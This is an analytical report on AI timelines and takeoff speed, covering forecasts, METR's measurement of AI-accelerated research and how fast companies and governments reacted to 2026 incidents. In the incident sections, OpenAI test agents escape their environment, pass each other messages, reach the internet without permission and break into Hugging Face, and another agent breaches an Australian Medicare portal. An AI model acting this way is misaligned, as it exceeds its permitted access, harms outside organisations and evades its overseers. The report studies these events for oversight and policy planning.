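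Whether early AGI suggests a fast or a slow takeoff depends on what the forecaster is uncertain about. Forecasters don't know how much compute AGI requires, so news that AGI is close is partly evidence that the requirement is low, which points to a fast takeoff. If they did know the requirement, the same news would point to a slow takeoff, because AGI would be arriving early as a result of useful AI having appeared early. In practice the requirement is very uncertain. In the table it changes the date of AGI by seven to ten years, while the width of the gap changes it by three, so early arrival probably goes with a fast takeoff overall.

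People who expect an early, slow takeoff can check their view against the fixed-requirement result. In the easy case, the same trade-off would turn a two-year takeoff ending in 2033 into a four-year takeoff ending in 2030, so AI would have to reach the 20% mark in 2026. Anyone who expects AGI within about four years, and a takeoff that lasts several years, has to believe that the takeoff has already begun or is about to begin.

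Takeoff may seem slower to people at AI companies than to everyone else, because AI is likely to take over much of their research first. Davidson gives a 25% chance that AI will go from automating 20% of all cognitive work to 100% in less than a year. When he measures takeoff by the share of AI research automated instead, the chance falls to 10%.

### Faster feedback loops

Forethought gives a different reason to expect early AGI to go with fast takeoff. Once AI can do research, it could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more chips. Software can change fastest because developers can test a new algorithm without building a factory, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster kinds of improvement first. If AI research is fully automated by 2027, most of the acceleration would probably come from software. Later accelerations are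 more likely to depend on chip production, which is slower to expand.

This reason doesn't depend on a low compute requirement, so it adds support to the argument that a common cause makes AGI arrive early and takeoff fast. But AI could also improve software in a late world, where it would have more chips to work with. Late takeoffs will be slower only if late arrival is a sign that software improvements weren't enough to set off rapid progress. That is plausible, but Forethought describes its work as a rough research note and doesn't estimate how much slower late takeoffs would be.

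### How strong a link to assume

Several things could weaken the link between early AGI and fast takeoff. If something other than compute holds back AI research, such as the years it can take to train new chip researchers, a low compute requirement might do little to shorten takeoff. If AI can improve software very quickly without extra chips, as Davidson and Houlden think it might, late takeoffs could be as fast as early ones. And if spending grows slowly, developers may need years to cross even a narrow gap.

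A planner can reasonably assume a moderate correlation, in which early arrival roughly doubles the odds of a takeoff under a year. Davidson's estimates for low and high requirements differ by about that much, and the AI Futures Project's simulations show an effect of similar size for a later period. The doubling is a working assumption rather than a measurement, because both groups built some of the correlation into their models. On Davidson's figures, even if AI arrives early, takeoff would probably last over a year.

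## How likely does the combination look now?

The chance of an early-fast world is the chance that AGI arrives within a few years, multiplied by the chance that takeoff is fast if it does. Few forecasters give both numbers, and they use different milestones. Several changed their minds in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

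### When advanced AI might arrive

The table compares five forecasts from 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The last row comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Stated in | Milestone | Forecast |
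|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | March 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
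| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | June 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and its predicted dates have changed a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland moved his median for the same milestone from about 2030 to 2027.

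METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even their model's most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simple extrapolations of several recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain measurement and on how quickly the speed-up has grown.

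Others who accept METR's findings are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, although he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Greenblatt's figures may now be too low. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

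Ord's median is much later, and a faster year at one company doesn't settle the doubts behind it. Benchmarks show AI mastering one skill after another, but they don't show how many skills remain. Recent gains have been largest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and the AI can practise thousands of times. Ord expects slower progress at work such as running a business, where each attempt takes months and can't be scored automatically.

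The Forecasting Research Institute's late median deserves some discount because forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But underestimating benchmark scores doesn't necessarily mean expecting AGI too late. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark progress and still disagree about timelines, because one of them thinks benchmarks are less informative about real work.

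### How fast takeoff might be

If AI reaches the AI Futures Project's two milestones, taking over AI research during 2027 and being able to do all white-collar work before 2028, the last part of takeoff will take only months. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also expects very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

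Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second conclusion still depends on whether the feedback loop between better software and faster research is strong enough to sustain that acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. Because the findings make both early arrival and fast takeoff more likely, they raise the chance of an early-fast world by more than either change would alone.

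Some people expect AGI within a few years, or think it already exists, but expect it to take much longer to transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suspects that this view is common among people who aren't very worried about AI. She adds that people with the very shortest timelines often use "AGI" to mean something milder.

Ord's version of the slow view doesn't depend on a weak definition. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who has enormous potential but couldn't yet run Apple. Some jobs require relationships and experience of rare events, and he guesses that learning such jobs might take six months to 20 years. Under Davidson's definition, this would slow takeoff itself, because AI can't readily automate a job it lacks the experience to do.

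### How low the compute requirement could still be

A low compute requirement is the main reason to expect early arrival and fast takeoff together. The author's own rough calculation shows that past training runs limit how low this requirement can be.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, had the largest training run with a published compute estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2025, they improved by a factor of 3⁵, or about 240, and Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If they became six times as efficient each year, the factor is 6⁵, or nearly 7,800, and the equivalent is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

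| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years | Grok 4's training in 2020 terms | Distance from a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 240 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.9 orders of magnitude |
| 6 times | 7,800 | 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.4 orders of magnitude |

Developers would have passed a requirement far below 10²⁹ FLOP before 2025, which is hard to reconcile with AI still being unable to do all cognitive work. A requirement near 10³¹ is still possible. At the recent growth rate Davidson and Houlden give, one order of magnitude a year, developers would reach it sometime between late 2025 and mid-2027. Late 2025 has passed without AGI, which is some evidence against the combination of sixfold gains and a requirement of 10³¹. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the definition gives developers two to five years to experiment with that much compute.

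The efficiency gains are the weakest part of the calculation. The published estimates mentioned earlier range from a little under threefold to fourfold a year, so sixfold is a high case. Errors compound over five years, so doubling the yearly gain multiplies the result by 32. Nobody can check directly whether developers in 2020 would have needed 240 times the compute to match Grok 4 or 8,000 times.

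The calculation also updates Davidson's upper limit on the effective FLOP gap. If Grok 4 couldn't do 20% of cognitive work and AGI needs 10³¹ FLOP, the gap is less than about two orders of magnitude, and developers could cross it in two years or less even without help from AI. If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, these training runs put almost no limit on the gap.

### Signs of acceleration

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before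 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but they can't explain why it has lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

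1. Software supplies only part of the growth in effective compute. If it normally supplies half and training compute keeps its old pace, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If it supplies two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, the rate of software progress depends on the square root of research labour, and improving software two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
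3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. By Davidson's 2023 rule for converting automation into output, a tenfold gain would mean that AI does between about 54% and 90% of research tasks. If so, takeoff within AI research is already well under way. By the same arithmetic, experiments hold progress back so much that ten times the labour only doubles the overall pace.

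Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times in informal polls. This seems to support Cotra's figure, but METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's point that faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic's automation index also rose quickly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, its AI, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. By extending this trend, Lifland and colleagues project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Both can be true if the work Claude doesn't lead takes most of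 the time.

### Evidence for slower progress

The acceleration is much less clear outside Anthropic. The best scores on Epoch AI's public index have risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Different ways of analysing Anthropic's own scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic may also have improved quickly because it was catching up with competitors. But its most capable models are unreleased, and a public index can't show an acceleration that appears only in those models.

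METR says its figure could also be too high because its index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because progress in the earlier years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI still can't work alone for long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that the real tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. His OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because he allows for unclear or impossible tasks. Forecasts that convert index scores into task lengths give numbers 33 and 41 times larger. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

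This is compatible with what METR found at Anthropic, where AI mostly assists researchers and does little work fully autonomously. A researcher who hands over fifty short jobs a day may work much faster even if AI could never finish a week-long project. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against imminent full automation than against a speed-up today. Full automation also requires AI to choose projects and recover from its mistakes.

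METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, are no longer much help in forecasting. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, counting only the gain over normal speed. For example, going from 1.5 to 2 times normal speed counts as a doubling, because the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.

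The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, which leaves open how much AI contributed. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so more spending on experiments could still explain part of it. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

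### A rough joint estimate

Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. In 2023, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at 40% if the compute requirement was low. Multiplying the two gives an 8% chance of both early arrival and fast takeoff. Replacing Ord's 20% with Greenblatt's 50% chance of automated AI research within five years raises the result to 20%. That result is somewhat too high because AGI comes after automated research, but it may also be too low because Greenblatt made his forecast before METR's findings.

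The AI Futures Project's numbers lead to a higher estimate. If AI can't yet readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, a takeoff that ends in AGI before 2028 will take about a year, and the project's 35–65% applies to early arrival and fast takeoff together. If AI passed 20% in early 2026, the takeoff would take almost two years. Nobody has measured the share for the whole economy, though AI may well have passed 20% in AI research.

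A reasonable estimate of the chance of early arrival and fast takeoff within five years is about 10% to 35%. The lower end makes sense only if you take Ord's doubts seriously, and the upper end only if you give a lot of weight to METR's estimate and the forecasts it changed. Early arrival with a slower takeoff is about as plausible, and late arrival remains a serious possibility.

### Telling a fast takeoff from a slow one

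If advanced AI arrives early, fast and slow takeoffs may look alike at first, because AI helps researchers and benchmark scores rise in both. The most useful evidence for telling them apart is what happens as AI takes over more of the research.

| Sign | Early-fast world | Early-slow world | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress, after allowing for growth in compute | Rises with each generation of models | Levels off, perhaps at two or three times the old pace | Months after the change, since a trend needs several models |
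| Share of research that AI leads | Climbs towards 100% | Stalls while people still choose and correct the work | Weeks to months later, if companies publish it |
| Length of real tasks that AI completes reliably | Grows from minutes to days within about a year | Grows over several years | About two months later, if companies publish it |
| Automation in other industries | Small until research is nearly automated | Spreads widely before AI can do everything | Possibly too late to warn of a fast takeoff |

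The first sign bears most directly on Davidson's feedback loop, but it is the hardest to measure. Even with a year of data, METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a further rise from 2 to 2.5 could go unnoticed for months. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

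The second and third signs could give earlier warning because companies can track them every month. In September, OpenAI published data on real tasks through July, and Anthropic published its automation figures for August. A sudden increase in either would suggest that AI was moving from helping researchers to replacing them. But as METR argued in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, research can accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. Anyone who waited for a figure near 100% would therefore miss much of the takeoff.

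According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed another public measure, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and developers can calculate it before they turn the base model into a product. Publishing it regularly could reveal faster progress before a release, but it would miss improvements from later training.

Total revenue is a poorer guide. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Anthropic had been growing ten times a year, compared with three to four times for OpenAI.

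How much warning these signs give depends on what companies disclose. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier.

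## How much time to react would there be?

If early arrival and fast takeoff share a cause, people are more likely to run short of time both before takeoff and during it. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter.

### What the correlation costs

Suppose takeoff begins either 3 or 15 years from now and lasts either 1 or 5 years, with a 50% chance of each start date and each duration. If the start date and duration are independent, the chance of an early, fast takeoff is 25%. If a single cause, such as the compute requirement, determines both, takeoff will be either early and fast or late and slow, and the chance that it is early and fast is 50%.

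| Years until takeoff | Length of takeoff | Total years | Value (natural logarithm of total) | Chance if independent | Chance if one cause decides both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.39 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 2.08 | 25% | 0% |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 2.77 | 25% | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 20 | 3.00 | 25% | 50% |
| **Average** | | **12 in both cases** | | **Value 2.31** | **Value 2.19** |

The average preparation time is 12 years with or without the correlation, so the correlation matters only if some years are worth more than others. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, with each extra year helping less than the one before. Compared with independence, the common cause replaces an eight-year world with a four-year one and a sixteen-year world with a twenty-year one. The four lost years lower the logarithm by 0.69, while the four extra years raise it by only 0.22. The average logarithm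 therefore falls from 2.31 to 2.19, which is equivalent to guaranteed preparation time falling from about ten years to about nine.

A weaker link between early arrival and fast takeoff lowers the average value much less. If early arrival only doubles the odds of a fast takeoff, as assumed earlier, the chance that both periods are short is about 29% and the average value is 2.29.

All these figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption of diminishing returns. If every year were worth as much as the last, the correlation would cause no loss on average. The loss could also be far larger than under the logarithm. For a project that takes six years and is useless until it is finished, a common cause lowers the chance of finishing in time from 75% to 50%. Measures with a long lead time (the time between deciding on a measure and its first effect) are closer to this case.

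### What a short takeoff leaves out

In a slow takeoff, AI would spend years able to cause serious accidents but not a catastrophe. People could learn from the accidents and change how they build and use AI. A fast takeoff would probably produce fewer such accidents, and people would have less time after each one before much more capable AI arrived.

Institutions would also be less prepared. Forethought expects that if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, there will be no binding international agreement on transformative AI and no major US government investment in AI safety research by then. It also expects that governments will have made little use of AI themselves.

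Hiring is slow too. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has supplied many AI safety researchers, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that pace, it would grow to between 1.5 and 2.4 times its size over the four years of the shortest case in the table. Over twenty years, it would grow to almost seven times its size even at the lower rate. More money would only partly make up for this. Forethought doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars without time to start new projects and train new people.

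Copies of AI systems could do much of the missing work, and many plans for keeping advanced AI under control rely on this. Developers would use trusted, weaker models to monitor stronger ones, help train them, protect important computer systems from them and do alignment research. This works only if the weaker models are good enough to help and the stronger ones aren't too far ahead of them.

Suppose AI is most useful for safety work while it can do between 50% and 90% of cognitive tasks. This period would last about four and a half months in a one-year takeoff and almost two years in a five-year takeoff. These estimates come from the simple calculation used earlier for the effect of automation, in which progress speeds up as less work remains to be automated.

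### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how long companies and governments took to react when AI systems did something dangerous. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
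|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity, and staff trace it to agents in a hacking test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
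| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and takes wider containment measures |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Staff moved quickly once they took the 19 July alert seriously, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after it came in. But by then the agents had been on the internet for more than eleven days and had finished breaking into Hugging Face six days earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signs could have triggered a faster response. Staff had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as May, but the leaders handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July.

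Luck also played a part. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, made the connection, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so the two companies would probably have made the connection eventually, but perhaps not within a day.

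Hugging Face was quicker to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI helped detect it, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The first commercial models the company tried refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and it now advises others to have one ready. AI may therefore also help defenders react faster during takeoff, if they have prepared to use it.

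Outside scrutiny took weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Both came more than six weeks after the attack. OpenAI also took three weeks to reply to questions that Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent on 10 August. Casar (2026) wrote again on 2 September to complain that the reply was insufficient, partly because the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for.

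### The Medicare breach

In the second incident, nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved non-public data. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company emailed the government on 10 September.

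The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't open it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government announced the breach on 24 September. The government had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records.

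The notice came 83 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have known about the breach. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told the government. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". A reporting rule could shorten the delay after a breach is discovered, but only better monitoring could shorten the delay before discovery.

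Late disclosure also makes an incident less useful as a warning. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026. The events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI said nothing for weeks, so outsiders couldn't learn from them.

Australian politicians acted fairly quickly once the Medicare breach was public. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee sent the government its early advice on 12 October, less than three weeks later. The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models. It had existed since August, which must have saved time.

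On 10 November, 144 days after the breach, the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a separate rapid review. AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator is also planned. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, so none of the new duties applies yet.

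### How long laws take

Companies and regulators usually get time to prepare after a legislature passes a law. New York's RAISE Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect about nine months later, on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal in November, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI rules the same month.

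From January, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York State, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California, whose law has been in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. If the Medicare breach had been a critical incident under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it told Australia. But the New York deadline starts only when a company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days. The report would also have gone to New York rather than to the Australian government.

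The RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to write a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. This could be valuable in a fast takeoff, because developers may never release their most capable models. However, a one-year takeoff would allow only about four summaries, and AI could change a great deal between one and the next.

Independent audits take longer to begin. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares New York's law with a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which adds audits of companies' compliance. Illinois adopted SB 315 in 2026 and it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. A one-year takeoff that began the day the governor signed the law would end before the first audit.

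Governments can also delay rules they have already adopted. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed those duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

### What would fit into a year

The next table compares these delays with takeoffs of one and five years.

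| Reaction | Time taken | Share of a one-year takeoff | Share of a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts stopping the tests after the 19 July alert | 5.5 hours | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| OpenAI starts stopping the tests after agents reach the internet | 12 days | 3% | Under 1% |
| Investigators publish detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack | 46 days | 13% | 3% |
| OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare breach | 83 days | 23% | 5% |
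| Australia announces new rules after the breach | 144 days | 39% | 8% |
| The RAISE Act takes effect after signature | 280 days | 77% | 15% |
| The first postponed EU duties start after the AI Act enters into force | 40 months | Over 300% | 67% |

A one-year takeoff would leave time for containment, public disclosure and a technical investigation. It would also leave time for an official inquiry if a committee already existed or a government could set one up quickly. A law like the RAISE Act would take effect before the takeoff ended if the governor signed it in the first few weeks, but it would apply for only about the last two months. Audits on the Illinois schedule and rules on the European schedule would come too late.

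A law written in response to an incident during takeoff would probably also come too late. Australia announced its plans 144 days after the breach. If parliament had passed them that day and given companies as long to prepare as New York did, the duties would have taken effect 424 days after the breach. That is longer than a one-year takeoff but less than a quarter of a five-year one.

AI would also advance further during the same delay late in takeoff than early on. If the 83-day delay in the Medicare case came at the start of a one-year takeoff, then by the simple calculation above, AI would go from 20% of cognitive tasks to about 30% before the government heard anything. If the delay came at the end, AI would go from about 62% to 100%. A government that heard about incidents within three months might seem well informed for most of the takeoff and then miss the most important part.

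Some legal responses need no new law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued after the Medicare breach that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Australia's task force was already examining whether OpenAI had broken any. Police and regulators could enforce existing laws within weeks, but those laws cover only the harms earlier lawmakers anticipated.

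These cases are weak evidence about a real takeoff. They are only a few incidents from one year, and an incident can stay hidden for months, as the Medicare one did, so the known ones may be those that people noticed unusually fast. The harm was also limited, and governments can pass emergency laws in days when they are frightened enough. New York chose most of the nine-month delay before the RAISE Act takes effect, and it could choose a shorter one in a crisis.

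Companies may also react faster next time. OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules for which warning signs staff must escalate and who can stop a test, and it has cut off or restricted much of the access the agents exploited. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that staff can now stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and testing.

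However, reactions could be slower in a real takeoff. Investigators spent weeks on a single attack in July, and a fast takeoff could bring many incidents at once while the systems involved were changing. The agents in both 2026 cases were trying to answer test questions, and OpenAI describes the July attack as a by-product of that. Even so, noticing the problem took much longer than responding to it, and an AI that was trying to stay hidden could take even longer to detect.

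## Why might early-arrival worlds deserve more weight than their probability?

Planners can't prepare equally well for every date on which AGI might arrive, so they have to decide how much each possibility counts. Probability alone is a poor guide, because extra effort might change little in a likely scenario and a great deal in an unlikely one. The usual rule multiplies the two:

**priority of a scenario = its probability × the improvement that extra effort would bring in it**

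Writers on the subject call the second factor leverage. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. A million dollars spent on early scenarios would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points if AGI came early, and the same sum spent on late scenarios would lower it by 0.1 points if AGI came late. On average, spending on early scenarios then lowers the risk by 0.06 points (0.2 × 0.3), and spending on late ones lowers it by 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1). Spending on late scenarios is still better, even though money does three times as much good in the early ones. Spending on early scenarios would be better only if money did more than four times as much good there.

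Leverage means how much difference one more dollar or researcher would make. A scenario can matter a great deal and still have low leverage, either because people have already done the useful work or because nothing anyone does will help.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for a wide spread of arrival dates, and he thinks people who work on AI safety already hedge strongly against early arrival. Greenblatt replied in March 2026 that most of them should still focus on early arrival, partly because of its probability. He estimated a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. He also thought effort would achieve more if AGI came early, because fewer people would have worked on the problem, the danger would be greater, and today's plans would fit the situation better.

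### Fewer people share the work

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a mathematical form of the argument from neglect in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He assumes that the difficulty of making AI safe is unknown and could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of success in the first case.

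He compared AGI within 20 years (by 2035) with AGI 20 to 70 years away, using rough estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, which suggests that extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though almost everyone thought late arrival was much more likely.

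The answer changes if work on a problem attracts more work. In Cotton-Barratt's second model the field grows exponentially, so a 1% boost today still leaves the field 1% larger whenever AGI arrives. That boost takes less work for whichever problem has received less so far. His colleagues' median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much, which makes extra work on the early problem 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as extra work on the late one. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

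Researchers' guesses about how much more work the late problem would receive also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 times. If the other medians stay the same, the first model's answer ranges from about 0.5 to 10, so replacing one researcher's guess with another's could reverse the conclusion.

Early scenarios can be neglected even when planners try to be even-handed. Suppose 100 people think AGI will arrive in either 5 or 15 years, with equal probability. They have 500 person-years before the early date. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, they have another 1,000 to prepare for the later date. So even if they devote the first five years entirely to early arrival, it gets half as much work as late arrival. In a growing field the difference would be larger. The exception is work that has to start now to be useful in fifteen years, such as building a movement.

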